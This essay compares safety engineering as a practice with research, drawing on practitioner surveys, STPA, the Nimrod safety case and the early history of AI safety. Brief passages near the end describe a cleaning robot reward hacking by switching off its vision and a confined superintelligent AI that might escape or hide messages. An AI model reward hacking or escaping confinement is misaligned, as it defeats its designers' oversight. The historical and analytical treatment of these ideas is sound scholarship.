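In *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), Gleirscher and Nyokabi surveyed people who work on safety-critical systems. They advertised an online questionnaire through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and similar channels between July and September 2017, and personally invited more than 20 people. Of the 124 people who answered at least part of it, 93 finished. Aerospace and automotive were the most common industries. Respondents' experience ranged from less than 3 years to more than 25.

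Only 23 of the 124 respondents had a background in safety science. The most common backgrounds were computer science (49) and electrical engineering (31), though people could choose more than one. Most respondents seem to have come to safety from another field, as one would expect from the SFIA levels.

One question asked how valuable various sources of knowledge are for decisions about safety:

| Source of knowledge | High or very high value |
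|---|---|
| Experience from safety-related projects | 89 of 97 (92%) |
| Expert opinion | 80 of 95 (84%) |
| Hazard lists from previous projects | 77 of 96 (80%) |
| Accident and incident reports | 67 of 96 (70%) |
| Inspection checklists | 50 of 95 (53%) |
| Co-workers' recommendations | 40 of 96 (42%) |
| Management recommendations | 16 of 96 (17%) |

Gleirscher and Nyokabi conclude that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and the memory of earlier projects. Two other survey results are consistent with this. Of 98 respondents, 56 gave inexperienced safety engineers the highest rating for harm to safety work, about the same proportion as for faulty hazard analyses. And 73 of 95 agreed that senior practitioners outperform junior ones.

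However, the question about sources didn't offer research papers as an option, so the answers can't show that practitioners value research less than experience. A handful of respondents added sources of their own, such as imagination, education and monitoring logs, and the published summary of these additions includes no research literature. This is only weak evidence that practitioners value research less, since people often leave optional write-in boxes empty. On a separate question closer to the issue, 54 of 95 respondents agreed with a statement about studying state-of-the-art safety principles, and 15 disagreed.

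The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers estimate that between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the people on each channel took part. They think the whole profession is 100 to 1,000 times larger than their sample and warn against drawing confident general conclusions from it.

Experienced people may also overrate experience. The survey measured opinions about what is useful, and nobody checked whether the respondents' decisions were good. Gleirscher and Nyokabi cite Rae and Alexander, who argue that experts' risk assessments measure risk poorly and are better used to describe it. If so, the one-in-a-thousand figure for the furnace deserves less trust than the list of ways it could explode.

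Respondents were much less confident about new technology. When asked whether existing standards and methods were adequate for applications based on AI and machine learning, 22 of 101 didn't know. Of the 79 with an opinion, 48 answered "not adequate", 23 "slightly adequate", 8 "adequate" and none "very adequate". By comparison, half of those with an opinion on medical systems thought the methods adequate or better. The survey was done in 2017, before today's AI systems existed, and many respondents had probably never worked on AI. Still, the answers suggest that experienced practitioners don't expect their usual methods to work everywhere.

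### How new engineers learn

If experience matters this much, companies need a way to pass it on. For *Learning to prevent disaster*, Maslen (2014) interviewed 34 new engineers, managers and technical experts in the Australian gas pipeline industry to study how this happens. The new engineers had formal training, but they also relied on informal mentoring and their own experience to learn about safety.

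The engineers in the study understood safety in different ways. Many thought first of personal safety, according to *Learning across generations for safe outcomes*, an account of the research in the trade magazine The Australian Pipeliner. When asked about their responsibilities, some talked about boots and high-visibility clothing. Engineers in construction, maintenance and operation were most likely to think this way. Young design engineers were more concerned with major accidents, such as the 1998 gas explosion at Longford in Australia and the 2010 pipeline explosion at San Bruno in California. They had mostly picked up this concern from colleagues' and mentors' stories and values. A few engineers had been involved in near misses, such as an excavator touching a live pipe, and said the experience had fundamentally changed how they made decisions.

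All the young engineers used the Australian pipeline standard, AS 2885, to some degree, and most had taken a course on it. People in the industry still thought the less experienced ones needed an expert's guidance to use it. Even when a standard contains the industry's best knowledge, someone has to know how to apply it to a particular pipe.

Mentoring is expensive because it takes up senior engineers' time. One company had an open-door policy and treated answering questions as part of the job, but others were reluctant to pay for long mentoring arrangements. Engineers who sat among people from other disciplines found it harder to get relevant advice. *Organisational factors for learning in the Australian gas pipeline*, based on 34 interviews in the same industry, likewise describes building expertise as largely informal and demanding a lot of resources. It also stresses that companies need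 to update their rules with what they learn. Companies that don't work at building expertise may lose it quickly. In the United States, many of the roughly 1,500 openings for safety engineers each year will be to replace people who retire or change occupation.

Engineers can also learn from accidents in other industries. *Case based learning among practicing engineers* (2020) describes five workshops in which 43 people from Australian pipeline projects discussed the Überlingen disaster of 2002, when two aircraft collided over Germany. *Finding the parallels* found that the participants took lessons for their own work directly from the story, without needing a prepared analysis of the abstract causes. However, they concentrated on the relevant parts and did not address every cause. These findings don't show whether the participants later made better decisions about pipelines.

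In Gleirscher and Nyokabi's survey, 72 of 96 respondents agreed with a statement about junior practitioners learning from senior ones, but only 38 of 95 agreed with one about juniors learning from accident reports, and 24 disagreed. Yet 67 of 96 valued accident reports as a source for decisions. Perhaps the reports are most useful to people who already know the work, or who have a mentor to explain how the reports relate to their job. The pipeline interviews fit that explanation, because the young engineers heard about the accidents mostly through colleagues' stories.

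In *Navigating the Theory-to-Practice Gap*, Butler-Morton, Ritz and colleagues asked three experienced practitioners to imagine managing a chemical plant and reason through five safety dilemmas. All three asked for details missing from the descriptions and drew on their own past to decide. The study is tiny, two of the three worked for the same company, and people may not do what they say they would. The researchers suspect that universities are part of the reason students find practice difficult. Engineering departments hire and fund people for research, so the teachers may have little industrial experience. Schön made a similar complaint four decades earlier.

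### Judgement and feedback

Why should experience be so hard to replace with teaching? Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a theory. It divides a safety engineer's competence into five dimensions, which are easy to illustrate with the refinery furnace:

- **Domain knowledge** is understanding how the system works, such as why a tube overheats when the oil stops.
- **Standards expertise** is knowing what the relevant standards require and how to get approval.
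- **Operational experience** is knowing how systems fail in reality, for instance that dirty gas tends to jam a particular valve.
- **Contextual understanding** is recognising that the same fire is worse next to a control room than in an empty yard.
- **Judgement** is the ability to estimate how likely and how serious an accident would be.

People can be strong in one dimension and weak in another. Siddique's examples are a compliance specialist who has memorised a car safety standard but doesn't understand control systems well enough to spot a new kind of failure, and an academic who knows the theory but has seen few systems fail. Few people are strong in all five dimensions, so companies need teams.

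Siddique claims that people gain operational experience, contextual understanding and judgement by repeatedly making predictions and seeing what happens, so they can't get them by reading more documents. On this view, these qualities are also hard to test for, because the right answer depends on the setting, experts legitimately disagree, and nobody can verify before an accident that a list of hazards is complete.

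Siddique applies this to engineers who use AI to analyse hazards. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85 per cent of the hazards and an AI system would find 65 per cent. If the engineer reads the AI's list first, it narrows their thinking, they spend most of their time checking it, they discard some of their own findings because the AI didn't have them, and their managers allow less time. With Siddique's assumptions about the size of these effects, the two together find only 68 per cent. If the engineer finishes an analysis before consulting the AI, they find 90 per cent. By the paper's formula, the AI would have to find about 84 per cent alone before reading its list first did no harm. (The paper gives 74 per cent, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

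Siddique's proposal is theoretical, and its values are illustrative, not measurements from real safety work. The five dimensions are also a proposal, although they match the IET framework and Generowicz's list of untestable skills fairly well.

The claim about feedback is plausible, but awkward for safety engineers, who get very little feedback on the accidents that matter most. Suppose a company has 100 furnaces like the one in the earlier example, each with two gas valves that jam about once in 25 years. Technicians will find about eight jammed valves a year, so the engineers will soon know if their estimate of the failure rate is badly wrong. But suppose they also estimate the chance of a death at 1 in 100,000 per furnace each year, when it is really 1 in 10,000. Over 30 years the company should expect 0.3 deaths. There is about a 74 per cent chance that nobody dies, in which case the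 engineers could retire without learning that their estimate was wrong by a factor of ten.

So experience should make engineers good at judging valves, alarms and operators, but much less good at judging the probability of a rare disaster. They can partly make up for this by learning from near misses and from accidents at other companies. They can also break a rare accident down into more common events, as the furnace calculation did, provided they don't miss any.

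### What hiring for experience proves

The career path fits the engineering practice model well. Employers hire people with bachelor's degrees, certificates depend heavily on years of work, and newcomers learn much of the job from colleagues. This is good but not conclusive evidence that much of the knowledge needed to keep plants safe is in the heads of experienced people. Employers may ask for experience partly because it is easy to check on a CV, or because a standard requires them to show that their staff are competent and certificates are a convenient way to do so.

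Job requirements are much weaker evidence that safety doesn't need research. Someone can use the results of research without being able to produce them, and the people who produce them may work elsewhere. Victorian boilermakers made safer boilers from mild steel without having to be metallurgists. A refinery that employs no researchers may still rely on research whenever an engineer looks up a failure rate or follows a standard. To find out how much, one would have to trace where the methods and standards came from, which job requirements don't show.

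The same caution applies to AI safety. Employers in the field hire largely for research ability, which shows what they think they need, but they could be wrong.

An AI company that used a refinery's hiring standards for safety engineers would also have trouble finding candidates. TÜV Rheinland's experts needed ten years in their field, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so nobody has ten years' experience of running a system like it. The company would have to hire people whose experience comes from aircraft, reactors or chemical plants. The ISA Working Group expects experts to cope with novel situations, but it also refers readers to guidance that whether competence transfers between jobs depends very much on context, even when the skills look similar. The company might therefore not know how much of an engineer's thirty years in refineries would apply to its systems.

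## How much safety engineering owes to research

Dangerous industries have become much safer, but it is unclear why. McDermid and Rae (2014), in *How did systems get so safe without adequate analysis methods?*, point out that fatal accident rates had been falling for decades across many industries, even though safety engineers were still analysing complex modern systems with methods developed for much simpler ones. Companies often applied these methods badly, and McDermid and Rae have similar concerns about safety standards.

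If fault trees and HAZOPs made refineries safe, then people who want to make something else safe should learn to use them. But if refineries became safe mainly for other reasons, those people could copy the methods faithfully and still miss the main cause.

### Possible explanations

McDermid and Rae connect the puzzle with high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with few accidents. People in these organisations take small oddities seriously. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives the example of a circuit breaker that pops in a cockpit. A high-reliability crew assumes that something is wrong with the aircraft, while a complacent crew assumes that the breaker is faulty again. An airline full of careful people might be safe even if its fault trees were poor. But it is hard to know how much these habits contribute if researchers choose organisations to study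 because they have good safety records. Experts also disagree about the theory of high-reliability organisations. *Safety III* (2026), which defends a systems engineering approach to safety, calls the theory the opposite of that approach.

Another possibility is that industries learned from their accidents. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) partly attributes the low failure rates of aircraft, railways, medical devices and nuclear reactors to this learning. The steamboats fit this explanation too. However, Engineering X's *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies* found that after most of the events it examined, efforts to apply the lessons typically stayed within the industry that had the accident.

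The old methods may also have suited their job better than it appears. According to a Gresham College lecture, older systems usually failed because a pipe corroded, a valve stuck or some other part broke, so engineers tried to ensure that no single broken part could cause an accident. Where they couldn't, as with helicopter rotor blades, they made the part extremely unlikely to fail. If broken parts caused most accidents, simple methods and better materials could have prevented most of them. Research would then deserve some of the credit, but more for work on metallurgy and aerodynamics than for work on safety.

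Finally, operators may rescue systems that designers got wrong. The computer scientist Tony Hoare had posed a puzzle like McDermid and Rae's when he asked why software was far more reliable than he expected without mathematical proofs that it was correct. *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020), a blog post about Hoare's paper, criticizes the paper for mentioning operators only as a source of error. Operators also notice faults and work around them. In the furnace example, half of the dangerous situations ended harmlessly because somebody shut off the gas by hand.

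All of these explanations are probably partly true, and they are hard to separate using accident records. According to *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018), accident statistics can help show whether a risk is acceptably low, but they are little help in improving engineering methods unless somebody investigates the causes properly. Investigators often stop before they have enough detail to be helpful. One safety expert interviewed for that paper thought software had caused many more incidents than anyone knew about.

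### Theorists, empiricists and practitioners

One might expect safety researchers to have settled the matter by now. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, argue that they have barely tried. They describe three groups who mostly work apart:

- Theorists propose broad explanations of accidents but seldom turn them into something testable.
- Empiricists pick one theorist's ideas and refine them without questioning the foundations.
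- Practitioners follow standards and laws more than theory or evidence. They see every day whether the theories fit reality but rarely record it in a form that researchers can use.

As a result, the manifesto claims, nobody has an empirical basis for preferring any way of managing safety over any other. Its main evidence is that systematic reviews keep finding many publications about safety theories but very few tests of whether acting on those theories helps, and most of the tests are poor. This is a worse position than medicine was in before the evidence-based medicine movement, because doctors often had good evidence that they ignored, while safety researchers have not produced enough evidence in the first place.

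Rae and colleagues judge the field by a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a line of research makes progress if its new theories predict something unexpected and at least some of the predictions come true. Newton's physics met this standard when astronomers found planets it had predicted, but the lack of an explanation for Mercury's orbit counted against it.

Rae and colleagues give "safety climate" as one example of a theory that fails. Dov Zohar introduced the idea in 1980 to describe a workplace's attitude to safety. Forty years later there were many questionnaires for measuring it and commercial programmes for improving it, but Rae and colleagues could not find a series of new predictions that had proved correct. A few researchers started seriously questioning the questionnaires after almost three decades, although specialists in organisational climate had been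 making similar criticisms for years.

They also complain about a "methods lottery". Universities want doctoral students to contribute something new, and a new method is the easiest way to show that, so thousands of theses each propose another way to analyse hazards. The inventor typically shows that the method could have prevented a famous accident. If companies then adopt it, other researchers treat its popularity as proof that it works. Real risk assessments go wrong in more ordinary ways, such as leaving out a major source of risk or using the wrong data. The analysis at Martinez, for example, missed the misaligned valve.

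The manifesto's proposed remedy is to study ordinary work instead of accidents, because accidents are rare and investigators have already interpreted them by the time a researcher sees them. Researchers should watch safety engineers at work before telling them what to change, develop a theory before measuring anything, and treat practitioners as partners. They should test methods by having practitioners apply them on real projects, and follow the standards of an established discipline such as psychology. Companies can help by keeping good records of what they already do. The manifesto also calls on reviewers to reject papers that ignore these principles, and predicts that far fewer papers will appear as a result.

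The manifesto is a polemic, and Rae and colleagues chose its examples. They also define safety science narrowly, counting only knowledge that applies across industries. A better airframe makes flying safer, but they leave airframes to airframe engineers. They acknowledge isolated successes within safety science, usually tied to a specific technology. So the manifesto is good evidence that general theories of safety have earned little credit for the fall in accidents, but it offers little evidence about technical research. Its complaint about missing evidence is more convincing, partly because Gleirscher and Nyokabi also thought that researchers had studied safety practice too little.

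### Whether standards work

Practitioners rely heavily on standards, so evidence that following a standard makes systems safer would strengthen the case for practice. In *Understanding safety engineering practice*, Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) say it is unknown whether following the functional safety standard IEC 61508 has this effect. The standard's committee based the requirements on members' experience and opinion, not on data about what prevents accidents. Osborne and colleagues leave open whether engineers produce safe designs because they follow a standard or because they care enough to do so.

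Osborne and colleagues suggest comparing three versions of safety work. Practice as desired is what would make the product acceptably safe. Practice as required is what is set out in the published standard and the company's own procedures. Practice as observed is what people actually do. Each gap between these needs a different remedy. A checklist helps if engineers skip steps in a good procedure, but if the procedure is bad, a checklist only makes them follow it more carefully. Some departures from the rules are improvements that nobody has written down.

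Osborne and colleagues tried part of this on a project developing safety-critical software for a British military aircraft. The project used a set of published software safety principles to represent practice as desired. One principle requires engineers to write safety requirements that address the ways the software could contribute to a hazard. Osborne and colleagues turned it into seven criteria, such as describing the software clearly and identifying the hazards it might contribute to. They then checked these criteria against ARP 4754A, guidelines that aviation regulators accept as a way to show compliance.

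The guidelines arguably met only one of the seven, a description of the system's operating conditions. They included no instruction to list system hazards. They referred to software design details but included no activity that would produce them, and they covered candidate designs but not who should choose the final one or when.

This is less damning than it sounds, because a published standard can reasonably leave some details to companies or companion documents. Hawkins also helped write the principles, so the study partly measures how much one group of experts disagrees with another. Aircraft developed under incomplete guidelines can still be safe.

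For the doctoral thesis *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice*, Osborne (2024) examined the company's own procedures and interviewed a safety engineer and a software engineer. The procedures left several of the gaps unfilled. The company divided its safety targets equally among ten systems, regardless of how much each contributed to a hazard. It claimed in its documents to have carried out a hazard analysis designed for software, but the analysis was a HAZOP that didn't consider how software fails.

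Yet the software seems to have been good. When the company reworked its safety requirements during an upgrade, it reportedly found "nothing wrong" with the existing code. The software engineer credited "great engineers doing the right thing", though nobody had formally recorded what they did. The engineer thought the rework showed the customer how safe the product was but didn't make it safer. The engineer also thought the project's successes depended on people rather than processes. Some new software written to safety standards was reportedly worse than it would have been without them.

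This is a small-scale version of McDermid and Rae's puzzle, and the answer favours practice, though not the practice that the rules prescribe. The evidence is thin, because engineers may tend to credit other engineers, only two people gave interviews, and failing to find a fault doesn't prove that there isn't one. Osborne also never watched anyone work. The "as observed" category was meant for direct observation, but it was hard to persuade even one organisation to take part.

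### Leveson's theory of accidents

The best case for research comes from Leveson's work on accidents in which no part fails. In 2004 she published STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a computer, an operator, a manager or a regulator, receives feedback and gives commands based on its model of what the system is doing. An accident can happen if the feedback is missing, the model is out of date or the command is wrong for the circumstances, even though every part meets its specification. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) summarizes this approach as locating the causes of accidents in the structure of the whole system, including its management, rather than in a simple chain of events.

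STPA, the method built on the model, has four steps. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask when each command could lead to a hazard, for instance by stopping too soon. Finally, they look for reasons the controller might behave that way.

In the English reactor accident, the command to leave all the controls as they were, which is usually harmless, was dangerous because it came right after the catalyst was added. An engineer who asked when that command would be wrong might well find the problem.

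Finding the cause of an accident is easy after reading about it, and this is the sort of demonstration that Rae and colleagues distrust. Trials on new problems are more informative. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees, and failure mode and effects analysis to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took these beginners longer. The students did not find it significantly harder to understand or use.

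Leveson and her colleague John Thomas make a stronger claim in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). They write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more. They also report that in some cases only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. This is an impressive test because the analysts couldn't rely on hindsight. But Leveson and Thomas developed and promote the method, and other results are less favourable. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis on a car's collision-avoidance system and found that both methods identified almost all the same types of hazard.

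STPA probably finds some problems that older methods miss, especially in software. But finding more problems may not reduce accidents, because some of the extra ones may be trivial and engineers may not fix the serious ones. No trial has measured STPA's effect on accidents.

Leveson and Rae's group also disagree about what STPA's popularity shows. Leveson takes its rapid adoption as a sign that industry needs more powerful methods. Rae and colleagues would expect a new method to spread whether or not it worked. They say STAMP has hardly changed since 2004, and that nobody has found a case where it and a rival model make different, testable predictions.

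### Certification methods from before software

Leveson's theory also explains why old methods could have worked well and then stopped working. Regulators still certify many systems with techniques devised 40 to 60 years ago, when the systems were mostly hardware. These techniques assume that accidents start with a failure, and analysts add backups until the calculated risk looks acceptable, as with the furnace.

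Leveson argues that software makes this procedure unreliable in several ways. There is no good way to estimate the probability that a program will do something unsafe. Software also connects parts of a system that used to be separate, so multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent gives the wrong answer. Operators now supervise computers instead of reading gauges and pressing buttons, and nobody can reliably predict how often they will make a mistake.

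Standards committees responded by demanding more rigorous development for more dangerous software. Leveson thinks the main problem is instead that the requirements are often wrong. In many software-related accidents, if not most, the program did exactly what its specification required, so more careful programming would not have corrected the mistake.

Her argument supports doing research, but it also gives reason to be cautious about it. Many computer scientists spent years on mathematical methods for proving that a program matches its specification. Hoare, one of them, admitted in 1996 that most of the failures had come from poor analysis of requirements or poor management, which these methods were not designed to fix. Closer contact with practitioners might have shown researchers earlier that they were working on a problem that caused few of the accidents.

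### The Nimrod and its safety case

Practitioners can fail just as badly. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, concluded that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The aircraft's design and modifications made over the years had created the danger long before the accident.

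The Nimrod had a safety case that should have identified this danger. BAE Systems prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and missed the most important risks. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". Almost everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

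This case suggests that experience and established methods are not enough. The companies had plenty of both, and their experience made things worse. Thirty years without such a fire is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, as in the example of the 100 furnaces.

Haddon-Cave thought that a carefully prepared safety case would have found the Nimrod's fire risk and prevented the loss, using methods that already existed. The accident therefore doesn't show that more research was needed. His recommendations were also mostly about practice, including shorter and more useful safety cases and a strong independent regulator for military aircraft.

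One badly prepared safety case also doesn't show whether safety cases work in general. Regulators in aviation, rail, nuclear power and oil and gas depend on them or something similar, yet Rae and colleagues found little or no research on whether safety cases make systems safer. The journal *Safety Science* first mentioned them in 1996, when they were already common in industry. In a review twenty years later, a group that included some of the original researchers was still calling for studies of their effectiveness. Even practitioners' opinions were poorly documented, which is why *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) interviewed nine of them.

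Part of the reason is that a direct test would have to be enormous. Suppose, using invented numbers, a plant without a safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, and a safety case cuts this in half. If researchers followed 1,000 plants of each kind for a century, they would expect about ten accidents in one group and five in the other. That difference wouldn't settle much, because even if safety cases did nothing, 15 accidents would split at least that unevenly about 30 per cent of the time.

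Rae and colleagues accept that researchers probably can't test broad claims about accident prevention directly, and recommend measuring the steps between a safety practice and its effect on accidents. For safety cases, a researcher could plant known hazards in the documents for a fictional design and see whether reviewers catch more of them when they also have a safety case. This would be much quicker than a century of observation. It would not show that safety cases save lives, but if reviewers missed just as many hazards with a safety case as without one, regulators would have good reason to worry.

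### Judged as a research discipline

Judged by what it produces, safety engineering is mainly a practice, because most safety engineers produce systems and decisions rather than articles. Even so, this is the test on which it looks most like a research discipline. According to the abstract of *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, the journal *Safety Science* published more than 1,000 articles in five years and rejected more than 5,000.

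Peers in safety engineering have difficulty establishing that a result is new and correct. Rae and colleagues say that safety research has no agreed core literature and no conventions of its own for designing or publishing studies. McDermid (2017), in *Playing Catch – Up*, suggests judging an academic discipline by how much of the challenge to its theories comes from within the discipline. He thinks safety engineering advances mainly by responding to developments in other fields, such as psychology.

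Safety engineering is clearly a practice on the other three tests. Its knowledge is held largely in standards and by experienced people, and at the military software company some of it was not written down. Safety engineers can show that they are competent without publishing. When the Nimrod's safety case failed, Haddon-Cave criticised individuals by name as well as their organisations, a risk researchers rarely face when their theories turn out to be wrong.

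Like medicine, safety engineering is therefore a practice with a research discipline attached, but its research is much weaker than medicine's. Research has contributed to it mostly indirectly, through better materials and components and a few ideas such as Leveson's. Hardly anyone has tested whether standards, safety cases or hazard analyses prevent accidents, so practitioners can't be sure which of their habits keep people safe.

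## How AI safety came to be organised and staffed as research

The Air Force developed a theory of system safety after missiles had blown up in their silos. AI safety developed in the opposite order, as the first people to work on it had theories about machines that nobody had built.

### An early call for "AI safety engineering"

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a new field under that name. He was reacting against machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral judgements. Most papers in that field argued about which moral code to install, and Yampolskiy thought nobody could settle the argument because people's norms differ. He wanted machines to be "inherently safe and law abiding" instead.

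The field Yampolskiy proposed, AI safety engineering, was a research discipline despite its name. He called it a "new science" and asked readers to start peer-reviewed journals and conferences for it. Its grand challenge was to design an AI that could redesign itself thousands of times and still prove to outsiders that it was safe. His paper cites work on robot ethics, on whether computers can feel pain and on recognising the faces of avatars, but no standard work on safety engineering.

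One of its ideas does resemble engineering. Suppose a scientist has two equally promising possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and asks a confined AI which to try first. If the AI gives the wrong answer, the cure arrives three years late, and a one-bit answer leaves little room for a hidden message. This limits the harm from a component that nobody trusts, much as a second valve does on a furnace. A panel of "trained AI safety engineers" would check each question beforehand. Its members would need to know the AI's design, its confinement and the latest work in machine ethics, but Yampolskiy didn't ask for experience with dangerous machines. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) conceded that an AI far more capable than people might escape any confinement, and called the method a stopgap.

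In MIRI's interview *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy compared the approach to product design, where the main question is whether the system strictly follows its formal specifications. Leveson would consider that test too weak, because the computer in the English reactor accident did exactly what its specification required. The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, objected that constraints might be enough for limited AI systems, but fully autonomous ones would have to want what people want. Yampolskiy agreed that safety engineering could not handle fully autonomous machines and concluded that nobody should build them, though he expected that somebody would. The problem Muehlhauser raised, making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, is now called alignment, and much of the field works on it.

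### A name and a research agenda

The name "AI safety" spread in 2015. That January the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, hosted about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and other experts in Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *2015 a year in review*, relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about AI safety before then, and nearly everyone at the meeting signed an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge research centre CSER, already listed "AI safety researchers" separately from AI scientists, giving as examples the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI.

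Within days, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for what Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) described as a global research programme. The institute then invited research proposals for $6 million of it. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy considered this an important step for a "nascent" field.

A founding research director of the UK government's AI Safety Institute gives a less flattering account of the name in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. The director writes that people worried about existential risk (human extinction or something comparable) adopted the term "AI safety" to make their work respectable. The term also covered ordinary problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This is one insider's interpretation of other people's motives, but it fits what happened next.

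In 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out an agenda that didn't depend on superintelligent machines. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as a case where designers had a task in mind and the system they built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They described five problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

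- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
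- **Distribution shift:** the conditions in use differ from those in training or testing, so a robot that learned to clean factories uses harsh chemicals in an office.

A safety engineer would call these hazards and ask how to remove them from a particular robot. Amodei and colleagues wanted methods that would work for many systems. For side effects, they doubted that designers could list everything a robot might break, so they considered a general penalty for changing the environment. If the penalty covers every difference from the starting state, the robot will also try to stop people from changing anything. A better version compares the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can be dangerous, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box, so they suggested comparing the outcome with that of a cautious policy already known to be safe.

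*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also proposed experiments, such as training a speech recognition system on a standard dataset and testing whether it could detect when noise or an unfamiliar accent was making it unreliable. In the announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and called the paper's five problems "minor issues today". The agenda was therefore practical by the standards of the field, but it was still meant to prepare for future systems.

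Amodei and colleagues praised safety work outside their field by researchers who had formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, that is, proved mathematically that it meets its specification. They added that this community had not worked much on machine learning, where such proofs were often not feasible. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a related reason not to rely on software safety engineering alone: people write the control structure of ordinary software explicitly, while an AI system learns its own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and looks for aspects of each that the 2016 framework did not adequately address.

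### Why they wrote papers and not safety cases

A safety case is about a particular system with a stated use and setting. In 2013 no superintelligent AI existed, so there was no system, use or setting to write one about. The furnace's engineers could estimate how often a gas valve jams because valves had jammed before, but there were no records of superintelligent machines failing. People could still reason about how such a machine might behave, or experiment on much weaker ones, and both kinds of work produce papers.

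This can't be the whole explanation, because system safety engineers also start work before there is a design, as they did with missiles. But the Air Force knew roughly what a missile was and, as the customer, could refuse to pay for a dangerous one. Nobody had ordered a superintelligent AI, and no regulator was going to review its safety case. The available rewards for safety work were research grants and publications, and Yampolskiy expected new journals to attract more scientists.

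The institutions that grew up around AI safety also suited research. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines four ways the community developed and spread its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions, none of which involves approving a system for use. Much of this happened outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and so escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

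The original reason for writing papers weakened once companies released powerful systems to the public. By then the field's funders, training programmes and senior people all came from research, which is probably much of the reason it kept hiring researchers.

### Two communities

Meanwhile, safety engineers were also working on AI. In the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), Francis Rhys Ward described two groups that used the term "AI safety". One group came from safety engineering and worked on current and near-term autonomous systems. Its members set safety requirements and gathered evidence that a system met them. The other group was newer and concerned with AI that might exceed human abilities. Its classic work dealt with decision theory, game theory and the goals of powerful systems. Ward knew both groups, since he had worked in York's programme on autonomous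 systems and was about to begin a doctorate at Imperial College London. He thought each could learn from the other.

Even their shared vocabulary could mislead. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, using "assurance" to mean monitoring and controlling a system in operation. At York the word covered all the work of showing that a system is acceptably safe, starting with the data used to train it.

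Citations give a rough measure of how closely AI safety is connected to a neighbouring field. In *AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers*, Gros, Devanbu and Yu (2023) picked 44 foundational works on the safety of highly advanced AI and counted the papers since 2012 that cited any of them. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Where the papers appeared | Papers citing a foundational work | All papers | Per 10,000 |
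|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning conferences | 225 | 24,731 | 91 |
| General AI conferences | 87 | 17,906 | 49 |
| Language processing conferences | 40 | 15,561 | 26 |
| Computer vision conferences | 17 | 21,192 | 8 |
| Software engineering journals | 5 | 6,082 | 8 |
| Software engineering conferences | 4 | 7,744 | 5 |

If software engineers had cited these works as often as machine learning researchers did, about 70 software engineering conference papers would have cited them. Only 4 papers did, one of them in a journal. But software engineering is not safety engineering, and most software engineers never work on anything that could kill someone. Gros and colleagues did not count papers at safety engineering venues, or how often AI safety researchers cite engineers. Even at machine learning conferences, fewer than 1 paper in 100 cited a foundational work. The counts therefore add only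 modest support to Ward's account.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. If AI safety researchers rarely write papers with ethicists at the same conferences, they probably work even less with engineers who don't attend them.

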